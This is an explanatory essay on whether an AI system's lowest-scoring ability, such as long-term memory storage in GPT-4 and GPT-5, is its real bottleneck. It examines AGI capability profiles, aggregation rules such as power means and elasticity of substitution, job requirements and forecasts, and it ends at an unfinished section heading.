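# Weakest-link reasoning about uneven AI capability profiles

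## Capability profiles and the step from lowest score to bottleneck

Weakest-link reasoning is the inference that the ability on which an AI system scores lowest is the one holding it back. People are tempted to make this inference because AI systems' abilities are so uneven. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reported that the best language models in 2025 could earn gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still did worse than most people on a well-known test of picture puzzles.

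The best-known low point is memory. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) scored two OpenAI models against the mental abilities of a well-educated adult. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57% overall and 0% on long-term memory storage, the ability to acquire new information from experience and keep it. GPT-4, from 2023, also scored 0% on storage. Hendrycks and colleagues called memory storage "perhaps the most significant bottleneck" on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Adam Khoja, one of their co-authors, and Laura Hiscott wrote more generally that a full system is "arguably only as strong as its weakest link".

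Forecasts rely on the step from lowest score to bottleneck. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close every gap in GPT-5's scores except memory storage, which they think needs a breakthrough. Khoja therefore gives a 50% chance that some company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028. On a smaller scale, anyone considering an AI system for a job has to decide whether a very low score in one area is a reason to wait.

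### How the profile is built

A capability profile is a set of scores, one for each ability, that describes an AI system. *A Definition of AGI* bases its profile on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which Hendrycks and colleagues regard as the best-validated model of human intelligence. Psychologists developed the theory over more than a century by giving people many different tests and using factor analysis, a statistical method, to find which results rise and fall together, since this suggests a shared ability. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning or visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities below those.

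Hendrycks and colleagues kept ten broad abilities, left out physical ones such as touch and motor skill, and gave each of the ten a weight of 10%. They split each ability into narrower ones, and a system earns a point or two by reaching a set standard. A model earns both arithmetic points by scoring above 95% on a collection of school word problems, provided it has not memorised the answers. They test induction with Raven's Progressive Matrices, a pattern-finding test, given once in words and once in pictures. A system earns no points below the human median, one point between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and two at the 90th or above. Memory storage divides into associative memory (4%), such as linking a face to a name, meaningful memory (3%), such as the gist of a story, and verbatim memory (3%), such as a telephone number.

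| Ability (each out of 10%) | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing written language | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving novel problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and manipulating information in active attention | 2% | 4% |
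| Long-term memory storage | Acquiring and keeping new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent and accurate access to stored knowledge | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-5's total as both 57% and 58%. The difference comes from working memory, which they score at 5% in their summary and 4% in the detailed breakdown. The detailed figures, used above, add up to 57%.

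GPT-4 scored zero on reasoning, memory storage, vision and hearing, so looking for the lowest score would have returned all four, with no way to choose among them. Between the two models, the total rose by thirty points while memory storage stayed at zero. That rise does not show that memory was unimportant, because the total is a plain sum to which memory storage can contribute at most ten points.

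The weights don't help identify the bottleneck either. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally because they took no position on which matter most in an AI system, and they accept that other weightings could be reasonable. They point out that reasoning tests predict people's performance on other mental tests, but that this correlation may not hold for machines. The 10% weight on memory storage therefore does not measure how much work depends on it.

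Which ability scores lowest depends on how the abilities are divided. Older versions of the theory treated long-term storage and retrieval as a single factor. On that division, GPT-5 would have 4 points out of 20 for long-term memory, which is still the lowest result in the profile but no longer zero. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) combines the same scores into two groups. Reasoning, working memory and speed form a "fluid" group at 46.7%, while knowledge, literacy, mathematics and both kinds of long-term memory form a "crystallized" group at 66.0%. The zero is therefore in the higher-scoring group. Without the two long-term memory abilities, the crystallized group's score rises to 96.7%. The placement of memory affected the paper's results more than any other grouping choice.

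A capability profile that is very high on some abilities and very low on others is usually called jagged. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 2023 study of knowledge workers by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who found that whether AI could automate a task did not correspond to how difficult people thought it was. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already observed this unevenness in 1988, noting that machines could manage high-level reasoning with relatively little computation but struggled with low-level perception.

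Human abilities are uneven too, so Morris and colleagues count a model as jagged only to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses differ from the human pattern. On two tests, they placed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro about two standard deviations above human experts in mathematics and about one standard deviation below the human average in visual reasoning. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above the human baseline on both tests, and the gap between its two scores was smaller. Two tests are very few, but they do show that a score can rise from below the human baseline to above it within one model generation.

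Morris and colleagues also point out that it is hard to tell whether a very low score in a profile of cognitive abilities will matter in use until someone checks that passing cognitive tests goes with doing practical tasks well. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a second group at Google DeepMind (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes its own list of ten faculties, which separates learning from memory and leaves out speed. They expect a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do, which is a much weaker claim than saying that the weakness limits the system as a whole.

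The GPT-5 column dates from 2025. An August 2026 copy of Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the framework lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and searches of the web, news and research literature found no official score for any 2026 model. Jolakoski and colleagues, writing in September 2026, still took their frontier-model figures from the original table. The 0% therefore describes only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and applying it to current models requires an extra assumption.

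### Weights, sessions and tools

Whether a language model "has" memory depends on how it runs. The model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. After training, the developer normally leaves the weights fixed, and using the model does not change them, which is why Khoja and Hiscott describe current models as "frozen".

A session is one continuous exchange with the model. During a session, the model works from its context window, which holds the text and other input it can take into account at one time. A user can paste in a company's style guide, and the model can follow it even though the guide was never in its training data. When a new session starts, the window is empty again unless something refills it. One way to refill it is retrieval, in which a program searches a store of documents, such as the web or a firm's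 own files, and places the relevant passages in the window. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a program, receives the result, and chooses again until the task is finished. Engineers call the surrounding software a harness. The model, harness, tools and stored files together make up the system that a customer uses.

Information can therefore outlast a session while the weights stay fixed. For example, an agent can write a note to a file on Monday and read it on Thursday. Hendrycks and colleagues disapprovingly call cases where a strength covers for a weakness in this way "capability contortions", and their examples include long context windows and retrieval. A more neutral term is "workaround", which means any way, inside or outside the model, of getting the result that a weak ability would normally supply.

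Long-term memory storage is also easy to confuse with continual learning, which means getting better at a job by doing it, as a new employee does over months. Khoja and Hiscott use the two terms interchangeably, but a system might keep a perfect record of every instruction it received and still be no better at the work after a year.

### Being useful and taking over a job

A binding constraint is a shortfall whose removal, with all else unchanged, would raise the amount or quality of work done. A list of scores alone doesn't show what effect removing a shortfall would have. Suppose an AI system drafts contracts well but knows no French, and it works for a firm whose clients all write in English. French is its lowest score, but teaching it French would add nothing to the firm's output.

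Which weakness limits an AI system also depends on what the system is for. A system is useful if people get more or better work done with it than without it, and they may supply whatever it lacks. A drop-in remote worker, meaning an AI system that could fill a remote job with no change to the job, is a much more demanding idea. An assistant that forgets everything overnight could be very useful to somebody willing to write it a page of instructions each morning, but it could not simply replace a colleague who has needed no briefing since her first week. Task redesign, of which the morning page is a small example, lies between the two. An employer changes the work, its inputs or how it is divided so that the weak ability is no longer needed.

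Hendrycks and colleagues define "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and they say that their score does not directly predict automation or the spread of AI through the economy. They treat economic value as separate from general intelligence, noting that the iPhone earned billions without being generally intelligent. They use the term "Replacement AI" for an AI that performs almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, and they leave economic measurement to others. Yet they also make a claim about use when they write that the lack of continual learning limits the utility of current systems.

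The definition implies almost immediately that GPT-5 is not an AGI. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) puts it, the definition requires parity across the whole profile, and a zero anywhere rules parity out. This conclusion is easy to confuse with the claim that missing memory is what limits the work GPT-5 can do, which no definition can establish.

### The five premises

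Written out in full, the weakest-link inference for memory needs five premises:

1. The score for long-term memory storage is near zero.
2. The system as deployed lacks the ability too, and not only the model under test conditions.
3. The work needs that ability, and not merely a result that the ability usually supplies.
4. Nothing else can supply it.
5. No other shortfall binds first.

For GPT-4 and GPT-5, the first premise is the published result, and the dispute is over the other four. The inference needs all five, so it fails if any one of them is false. That failure would leave open whether weak memory limits these models.

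*A Definition of AGI* includes a test item in which a user asks the system to format a balance sheet "to match the new standard discussed this week". A model that receives this request in a fresh session, with no record of the discussion in its context window, cannot identify which standard the user means.

A deployed system may do better at memory storage than the model does in testing. Testers have to open a new session and switch off external tools, whereas a product may come with saved notes, a search function and access to last week's messages. A different test, ARC-AGI-3, shows how much the surroundings can matter. It puts an agent into unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions and leaves it to work out the goal. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on this test with the standard harness and 99.9% with one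 that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The second harness provided continuity within a test, not memory over weeks, so the result does not refute the zero for memory storage, but it does mean that a score can depend on both the model and its harness. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system for this reason, including built-in tools, though they concede that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

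A job may require a result without requiring the ability people usually use to produce it. A human bookkeeper formats a sheet correctly because she remembers Tuesday's discussion, but her employer wants a correctly formatted sheet, however it is produced. In other jobs, the ability and the result are harder to separate. An account manager may have learned over a year what a client will and will not tolerate, without ever being able to write it down. If that knowledge is what makes her valuable, an employer cannot get the result without the learning.

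Even if the work does need information from last week, the fourth premise, that no substitute will serve, looks doubtful for the balance sheet, since somebody could save the new standard as a file that the system reads every time. The general issue is compensability, the degree to which strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Economists measure something similar with the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input can replace another; when it is low, the scarcest input limits output. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that long contexts and retrieval are poor substitutes for memory, especially in tasks that last days or weeks. A workaround may also succeed but require extra computing or somebody's time, and then the fourth premise is neither plainly true nor plainly false.

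The last premise requires comparison with everything else that could go wrong. GPT-5 scored zero out of four points for avoiding hallucination (confidently stating things that are untrue) and zero out of two for visual reasoning. According to Khoja and Hiscott, it gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of specific facts taken without internet access. If a system misreads the scanned receipts or invents a figure, the balance sheet will be wrong however well it remembers the format. A low score can also reflect a weakness other than the one being tested. On Raven's matrices, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text instead of images, so their lower scores on the image version were probably due to weak perception rather than weak reasoning. Some obstacles don't appear in any capability profile. For example, a system without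 permission to open the firm's ledger will not produce the balance sheet, however good its memory is.

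## How scores combine into overall performance

How much a zero lowers a system's overall performance depends on the rule for combining the scores. *A Definition of AGI* uses a plain sum, in which a zero removes only that ability's ten points, so a system with full marks for everything except memory storage would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues write that such a system would suffer from a form of "amnesia" that severely limited it, and they recommend publishing the whole profile for that reason. They may well be right about the amnesia, but that conclusion doesn't follow from the sum and requires a rule under which missing memory also reduces what the other nine abilities contribute.

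Changing the weights doesn't provide such a rule. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to equal weights because they make 0% on memory storage no worse than 0% on speed. Reynolds argues that a slow system can still learn, but one that retains nothing cannot build on experience. Reynolds proposes basing the weights partly on how closely each ability tracks general intelligence in people, and partly on a judgement about which abilities the others depend on. Yet the paper's illustrative weights give memory storage 7%, less than the original 10%, and raise GPT-5's total from 58% to about 65%. Reynolds offers these weights only as a starting point, but in any weighted sum, a zero on one ability can lower the total by no more than that ability's weight.

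### The power mean

The power mean is a family of averages that includes both the ordinary average and the minimum. For a system with n scores, each between 0 and 1, the power mean with exponent p is:

M = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

The formula raises every score to the power p, averages them, and raises that average to the power 1/p. When p is 1, the result is the ordinary average, which for ten equally weighted abilities equals Hendrycks and colleagues' total. As p falls, low scores pull the result down further. At p = 0 the formula is undefined because 1/p is, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of all n scores. At p = −1 the result is the harmonic mean, n divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. As p goes to minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. For a system with two scores, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary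 average is 0.5, the geometric mean 0.3, the harmonic mean 0.18 and the minimum 0.1.

The exponent also determines which improvements raise the overall score most. At p = 1, an extra point adds the same amount whichever ability gains it. At p = 0, the effect of an extra point is inversely proportional to the ability's current score, so adding a point to a score of 10 raises the overall score about nine times as much as adding one to a score of 90. Under the minimum, the overall score rises only when the lowest score does, and raising that score alone stops helping once it reaches the next lowest.

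When several abilities tie for the lowest score, improving only one of them does not raise the minimum. GPT-4 scored zero on four abilities, so perfect memory storage would have left its minimum at zero, as would perfecting any one of the other three. By this rule, none of the four was a binding constraint. GPT-5 has a single zero among its ten broad abilities, but Hendrycks and colleagues also score 47 narrower ones, and GPT-5 has zeros on 18 of them. Only three of the 18 belong to memory storage. The others include keeping a musical beat, finding a path through a maze and reacting quickly to a signal. If the minimum is taken over all 47, perfect memory storage would not raise GPT-5's minimum either.

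### Elasticity and the effect of a zero

Economists call the same formula the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. They use it to describe how inputs such as machinery and labour combine into output, and some growth models apply it to the tasks that make up an economy. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage change in the ratio between two inputs when the relative value of an extra unit of each changes by 1%.

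The elasticity follows from the exponent. In the power mean, an extra unit of the first input is worth (s₁/s₂)^(p−1) times as much as an extra unit of the second. If the ratio s₁/s₂ rises by 1%, this relative value falls by about (1 − p)%. Turning that around gives:

elasticity = 1 / (1 − p)

The ordinary average has an infinite elasticity of substitution, which means one input can fully replace another. The geometric mean has an elasticity of 1 and the harmonic mean an elasticity of ½. The minimum has an elasticity of 0, as with shoes, where an extra left shoe is useless without a matching right one.

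A single zero score makes overall output zero when the elasticity is 1 or less, but not when it is above 1. Above 1, p is positive, so the zero score adds nothing to the sum and the other scores keep output above zero. At exactly 1, the formula multiplies the scores together, so one zero makes the product zero. Below 1, p is negative, so as a score approaches zero, that score raised to the power p grows without limit, and so does the average. Raising the average to the power 1/p, which is also negative, then brings output down to zero.

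At an elasticity of 1 or below, any zero input gives zero output, however strong the other inputs are. The hypothetical system with nine perfect scores and no memory scores 90% at p = 1, 81% at p = 0.5, 35% at p = 0.1 and zero at p = 0. Someone who thinks a system with no memory is useless doesn't have to accept the strict minimum, since any elasticity up to 1 implies the same thing.

Some proposals for measuring AI deliberately adopt rules of this kind. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) combines its scores in a weighted geometric mean, and one advantage it lists is that a zero on any axis makes the total zero. Burnell and colleagues publish no total. They compare a system with a sample of adults on each of ten faculties, and one profile they describe is a system that scores above the human median on all ten. This is a minimum rule, because a system fits the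 profile only if its lowest result is above the median. But they use it to describe a level of general ability, not to estimate how much work a system can do.

### Fourati's measure

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied the power mean to the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate competence in every essential ability, and that an ordinary average lets strong abilities hide the complete absence of another. The argument draws partly on psychology, where people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others, and limits on working memory or speed can hold back a person's reasoning. Fourati also points to engineered systems, whose overall performance often depends on the weakest component. These points give reason to doubt that AI abilities substitute perfectly for one another, but they don't establish a particular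 exponent for the power mean.

Fourati calculated the power mean for every exponent p from −1 to 1 and averaged the results. This average is the area under the curve of the power mean against p, divided by the width of the range. Fourati excluded the strict minimum from this range as a poor measure of progress, because it does not rise until the weakest ability improves.

The table below gives the published results for both models. Fourati used the first version of Hendrycks and colleagues' scores, in which GPT-5 has 50 out of 100 for working memory and 58 overall. Fourati also simulated a future model, labelled "GPT-6?", by raising GPT-5's memory storage from 0 to 30 and leaving everything else unchanged. The last column shows that case recalculated from the formula. The row for the minimum comes directly from the ability scores.

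| Combining rule | Elasticity | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with memory at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (ordinary average) | Infinite | 27 | 58 | 61 |
| p = 0.5 | 2 | 16 | 50 | 58 |
| p = 0 (geometric mean) | 1 | 0 | 16 | 55 |
| p = −0.5 | ⅔ | 0 | 0 | 53 |
| p = −1 (harmonic mean) | ½ | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Area under the curve, p from −1 to 1 | – | 7 | 24 | 55 |

GPT-5's overall score ranges from 0 to 58 depending on the exponent. If its memory score were 30 instead of 0, the same exponents would give overall scores between 50 and 61. Most of the variation in GPT-5's overall score therefore comes from how each rule treats that one zero.

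Fourati concludes from the simulation that modest improvements in the weakest abilities can produce disproportionate gains. This is true of the formula, but it is not evidence about AI systems, because the simulation changed a number in a table and did not measure what a model with better memory could do. Evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as whether people found GPT-5 more useful than GPT-4 even though both have a lowest score of zero.

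### Where the 16 comes from

A geometric mean that includes a zero should be zero, but GPT-5 scores 16 because Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth to stop the calculation from collapsing. This floor has a large effect on the result, although Fourati calls it small enough not to affect the scores. It leaves the other nine scores unchanged, but with ten abilities, the geometric mean takes a tenth root, and the tenth root of one millionth is about 0.25. The other nine scores contribute a factor of about 0.62, and 0.62 × 0.25 is about 0.16, or 16 out of 100.

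Nothing in GPT-5's test results favours one millionth over any other tiny number. Repeating the calculation with different values for memory storage gives very different answers:

| Value used for memory storage | Geometric mean for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Exactly zero | 0 |
| One billionth | 8 |
| One millionth (Fourati's floor) | 16 |
| 0.1% | 31 |
| 1% | 39 |
| 30% (the simulated improvement) | 55 |

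Each time the floor is lowered by a factor of a thousand, the overall score halves. No memory test could distinguish a score of one millionth from one of one billionth, so GPT-5's overall score of 16 reflects Fourati's choice of floor at least as much as the model's abilities.

The area under the curve has the same problem, since it averages over the exponents at which the floor matters. With a floor of 1%, GPT-5's figure rises from 24 to about 36. Fourati supports the 24 by comparing it with GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-4's 7 is also close to its score of roughly 6% on another hard reasoning test. These matches are weak support because there are only two of them, they compare percentages that measure different things, and a different floor would have removed the match for GPT-5 without any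 change in the model.

The floor also accounts for most of the simulated improvement. Raising memory from one millionth to 30% lifts the geometric mean by about 40 points, and about 24 of those come from the first percentage point of memory. A model that could recall one item in a hundred from last week would therefore get more than half of the gain, even though it would be too unreliable to trust with remembering the new format for the balance sheet.

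Fourati also used geometric means within each broad ability, where there are more zeros. GPT-5's reasoning score then falls from 70 to 19, or to 5 if every narrow ability has the same weight. A single zero for adaptation causes this drop. Adaptation is the ability to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback, and it is worth only one of the ten points for reasoning. Hearing falls from 60 to nearly zero. So the result depends on whether the evaluator applies the rule to broad or narrow abilities, as well as on the exponent and the floor.

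### Choosing an exponent

Researchers who want to match AI systems to jobs have to choose an exponent too. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) estimated the abilities of six models from their answers to about 19,500 test questions. They then asked 410 employees to pick the five abilities that mattered most for each of their five main work activities, and to divide 100 points among those abilities. The researchers used these points as weights in a power mean, which gave every model a suitability score for each of 18 activities, such as checking, researching and building rapport.

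They set p at 0, which they describe as a preference rather than something they inferred from data. They say p should be lower where a task needs competence in every important ability, and higher where strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Their geometric mean doesn't need a floor, because their method estimates every ability as a positive number. This is another sign that the collapse to zero depends on the scale as well as the rule.

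The choice of exponent p made little difference to how the models ranked. As Prunty and colleagues varied p, nearly 12 of the 15 pairwise orderings between models stayed the same on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro remained first for 17 of the 18 activities, losing first place only for administrative work at p = 2, where outstanding strengths dominate. The six models had very similar patterns of strengths and weaknesses, which helps explain the stability. An employer choosing between them could mostly ignore the exponent, but it would matter for deciding which ability to improve, because it determines how much each improvement adds to overall performance.

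How far gains in one area should make up for failures in another may differ between uses of the same system. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) separates two conditions for adding scores together. First, a point must mean the same thing on each scale, which isn't ensured by putting a legal score and a mathematical score on a scale from 0 to 1. Second, it must be acceptable for gains in one area to offset failures in another, which depends on what the score is for. A sum might be acceptable as a general description of a model and still be a bad basis for authorising its use.

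Reynolds illustrates this with invented figures for a law firm that uses AI to draft research memos. After review by the firm's lawyers, 1 of 200 memos on termination clauses (0.5%) still has a serious defect, compared with 18 of 200 on reasonable notice (9%). The firm accepts a defect rate of at most 3% and rejects any memo that cites a source nobody can find. If it wants to use the system for both kinds of request, the excellent results on termination clauses don't make up for the failures on reasonable notice. Those failures don't matter if the firm only needs memos on termination clauses. Whether the system is acceptable depends on the standard each use has to meet, which a capability profile doesn't include.

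### Scores and requirements

Another way to combine scores is to compare each one with the level the job requires. Prunty and colleagues use the example of a high jumper. If she can clear up to two metres and the bar is at three, we can predict that she will fail. Her success rate on past attempts, say 85%, is of little help in predicting the next jump, because the bar may have been low.

The simplest version of this rule divides each score by the required level and takes the lowest result:

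performance = minimum of (score ÷ required level), over the abilities that the job requires

A ratio of 1 or more means the system meets the requirement, and any surplus doesn't help. An ability that the job doesn't require drops out of the calculation, even if the system's score for it is zero. Economists use the same form for production with fixed proportions, where each unit of output needs a set amount of every input.

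GPT-5 scores 0 for memory storage, 40 for vision and 70 for reasoning. One job requires no memory storage, 20 for vision and 90 for reasoning. The ratio of score to requirement is 2 for vision and 0.78 for reasoning, so reasoning limits GPT-5 on this job, and even perfect memory storage would not improve its performance.

A second job has the same requirements for vision and reasoning but also requires 60 for memory. The ratio for memory is 0, so memory is the binding constraint. If the memory score rose to about 47, its ratio would also be 0.78, and further progress would require better reasoning as well. A third job, which requires 80 for vision, 60 for reasoning and no memory, would be limited by vision.

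The profile is the same in all three cases, but the binding constraint differs. A capability profile is therefore not enough to identify the binding constraint without the job's requirements, even if the minimum is the right rule. The lowest score is the binding constraint only if the job requires enough of that ability to make its ratio of score to requirement the lowest too.

Dividing scores by requirements makes sense only if both are on the same scale. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) provides such scales. It rates each test question from 0 to 5 on how much of each ability the question demands. It then defines a model's ability as the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time, on questions that demand no more than that level of any other ability. On one knowledge scale, for example, a model had an ability of 4.3.

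Prunty and colleagues build on this method when they estimate abilities. For each ability a test question requires, they calculate the logarithm of ability divided by demand, which they call the margin. A positive margin means that the model has more of the ability than the question demands. They then combine the margins with a "soft minimum", a formula with an adjustable setting that determines how much the lowest margin counts, ranging from the plain average to the strict minimum. Suppose a question draws on two abilities and the margins are +2 and −1. The average is 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% chance of success if nothing else affects the result. The strict minimum is −1, or 27%. The intermediate setting they chose gives about −0.36, or 41%.

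Prunty and colleagues chose the setting by simulation. They created 20 artificial models with known abilities, generated answers for them, and checked how well the method recovered those abilities. The average correlation between true and recovered abilities was 0.79 with plain averaging and 0.84 with the setting they adopted. Because they used the same rule to generate and analyse the answers, the result shows which rule makes abilities easiest to estimate, not how abilities combine in real tasks. They leave that question to future research.

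Prunty and colleagues did not measure how much of each ability the workplace tasks demand. Rating every task in a company this way would have taken too much of the employees' time, so they asked how important each ability was instead. But a receptionist may consider memory the most important ability in her work and need only a modest amount of it. They therefore describe their results as a way to compare models, not as a prediction of whether any of them will succeed.

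Even a direct rating of demands would describe what the work requires of a person. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where people rely heavily on planning and remembered procedures, while AI systems often succeed by matching statistical patterns. A memory requirement of 60 that is accurate for a person could therefore be too high for an AI system that does the same job differently.

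## The case that the weakest ability caps the system

Hendrycks and colleagues compare general intelligence to an engine's horsepower and the ten abilities to its parts. On this view, the weakest parts limit the whole engine, which a plain sum doesn't capture because it treats the abilities as separate contributions to a total. They write that several critical parts of the AI engine are "highly defective", and that this severely limits its power however well the other parts run.

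The comparison is somewhat persuasive because people rarely use one ability at a time. Solving advanced mathematical problems requires reasoning as well as mathematical knowledge. Following a film requires hearing, vision and working memory, so a viewer who misses the dialogue will misunderstand scenes that she sees clearly.

The argument extends easily to long-term memory storage, though none of Hendrycks and colleagues' examples of this interdependence involves it. A model with no stored memories can apply its other abilities only to what it learned in training and what is in its context window. Suppose a client rejected a proposal in March, and an AI assistant is drafting the next one in June. However well the assistant reasons and writes, it may make the same proposal again if its context window doesn't include the rejection. The missing memory makes its strong reasoning and writing less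 valuable, an effect that a sum can't represent. Failures like this would explain why Hendrycks and colleagues expect "amnesia" to severely limit even a system that scores 90%.

The argument is weaker for work that doesn't depend on earlier sessions. A mathematician who wants a proof, for example, can state the whole problem at the start of a session. The engine comparison doesn't show how much work is like that. Weak memory could be like a blocked fuel line, which stops an engine, or like a worn piston ring, which only reduces its power.

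### The objection to workarounds

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that engineers can put information, such as a note about March, into the context window, and that programmers load entire codebases into long ones. But they object that this is inefficient and takes a lot of computation, and that a very full window can overload the model's attention, the mechanism that picks out the relevant parts of its input. They conclude that long contexts fail for tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated information.

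Hendrycks and colleagues argue that retrieval hides two weaknesses in a model's memory. Looking up facts on the web makes up for the model's unreliable access to what it learned in training. It also hides a weakness they consider more serious, which is that the model has no lasting, updatable record of its own experience, such as its private dealings with one user. An engineer can point the search at private documents, but they regard this as looking up facts in a database, which can't replace the integrated memory that learning requires.

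Hendrycks and colleagues say that workarounds can create a "brittle illusion of general capability". Anyone can test whether the capability is brittle by giving a system with notes and search several weeks of work, but whether it is an illusion depends on the definition of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a system has the abilities that people have, so they test for each ability instead of setting general tasks that a system might solve by compensating for a weak one. For that purpose, they have good reason not to count a saved file as memory, but an employer who needs a correctly formatted balance sheet does not.

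For memory, they require a component that learns, but it need not be part of the original model. Their example is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that engineers can train without changing the original ones. An adapter that kept adjusting to the system's experiences might count as long-term memory.

### Memory as the hardest gap to close

Hendrycks and colleagues also worry that people who mistake workarounds for real abilities will misjudge when AGI will arrive. Khoja and Hiscott try to avoid this mistake by looking only at the abilities on which GPT-5 loses points and asking how large an advance each needs. They distinguish routine research and engineering from "standard breakthroughs", such as the first reasoning models in 2024, and from paradigm shifts on the scale of the transformer, the design behind most modern language models.

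Khoja and Hiscott classed nearly every gap as routine, mostly because scores were already rising. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. GPT-5 often stated falsehoods, but Anthropic's Claude models did this much less often, which suggested that known methods could reduce the problem. There was less evidence for intuitive physics. When asked whether the events in a video were physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance, and Khoja and Hiscott relied on a general expectation that progress elsewhere would carry over.

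Memory storage is the exception, since its score had not changed. Khoja and Hiscott think closing this gap needs a standard breakthrough but probably not a paradigm shift. Khoja gives an 80% chance that a public model will score above 95% by the end of 2030, up from 50% two years earlier.

*Continual Learning*, a researcher's blog post on the same scores, argues more pessimistically that nobody can predict when the ability will appear, because there is no upward trend to extend, and that any confident date for AGI is an illusion. However, a score of zero may give little warning of a rise. GPT-4 scored zero on reasoning in 2023, and GPT-5 scored seven out of ten two years later, after the breakthrough of 2024. Khoja's dates are a judgement about how research will go, not an extrapolation from the scores.

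The forecast depends on memory because memory storage is worth ten points, and no system can pass 95% without earning more than half of them. Memory is therefore a bottleneck for the forecast, however much or little it affects anyone's work. The gap that takes longest to close may also differ from the one that causes users the most trouble today. Khoja and Hiscott make their remark about the weakest link in their conclusion, where they explain why it is useful to know which skills are missing. They qualify it with "arguably" and do not measure how far the weakest ability holds back the others.

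### Patel's argument from use

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, reached a similar conclusion without using a capability profile. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to build language-model tools to help produce his podcast. He had the models turn automatic transcripts into readable text, pick out clips to post online and write essays with him passage by passage. These short, self-contained, language-only tasks ought to suit a language model, but he rated the models 5 out of 10.

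Patel blames the lack of continual learning. He thinks people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. His human editors became very good by noticing what interested him and what his audience liked. With a model, he could only keep rewriting the instructions, and this produced nothing close to the same improvement.

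He compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When the first makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. Each new student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker, but nobody learns to play, however good the notes become. The example works well for skills that people can't put into words, but it makes the situation look worse than it is, because each student is a beginner. A language model starts every session with a great deal of skill, so it is more like an experienced saxophonist who has just joined a band, and notes on how the band likes its songs would help her much more than they would help a beginner.

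Patel's best evidence comes from writing essays with a model. Its first four or so paragraphs are bad, so he rewrites each one and shows the model the result, and then it begins to make good suggestions. The model and the task stay the same, and the main change is how much the model has seen of his preferences. This is close to a direct test of a binding constraint, because supplying the missing knowledge improved the work. The model loses what it picked up when the session ends. Patel could paste his rewritten paragraphs into the next session, but that would test only how well a model can imitate a sample, and he wants one that keeps improving.

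Patel doubts that summaries can preserve this kind of knowledge. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, condenses a long session into a summary and continues from it. He found that it would often undo an improvement to the code they had worked hard on together, because the summary left out the reason for it. If this happens in programming, where most of what matters is already text, he expects worse in other fields.

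Patel returned to the point in 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He considers whether a long enough context window could hold an employee's first six months, and answers that storing everything a model has seen doesn't scale. With Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, the working record grows by 320 kilobytes for every token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of one. A million tokens, or roughly an hour of video, would need 320 gigabytes. Newer designs can shrink the record, but Patel also thinks that people learn by compressing experience into intuitions, so he wants models to store what they learn in their weights. But training needs far more examples than people do, so a session that teaches a person a great deal may still contain too little to train a model.

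### Company-specific skills

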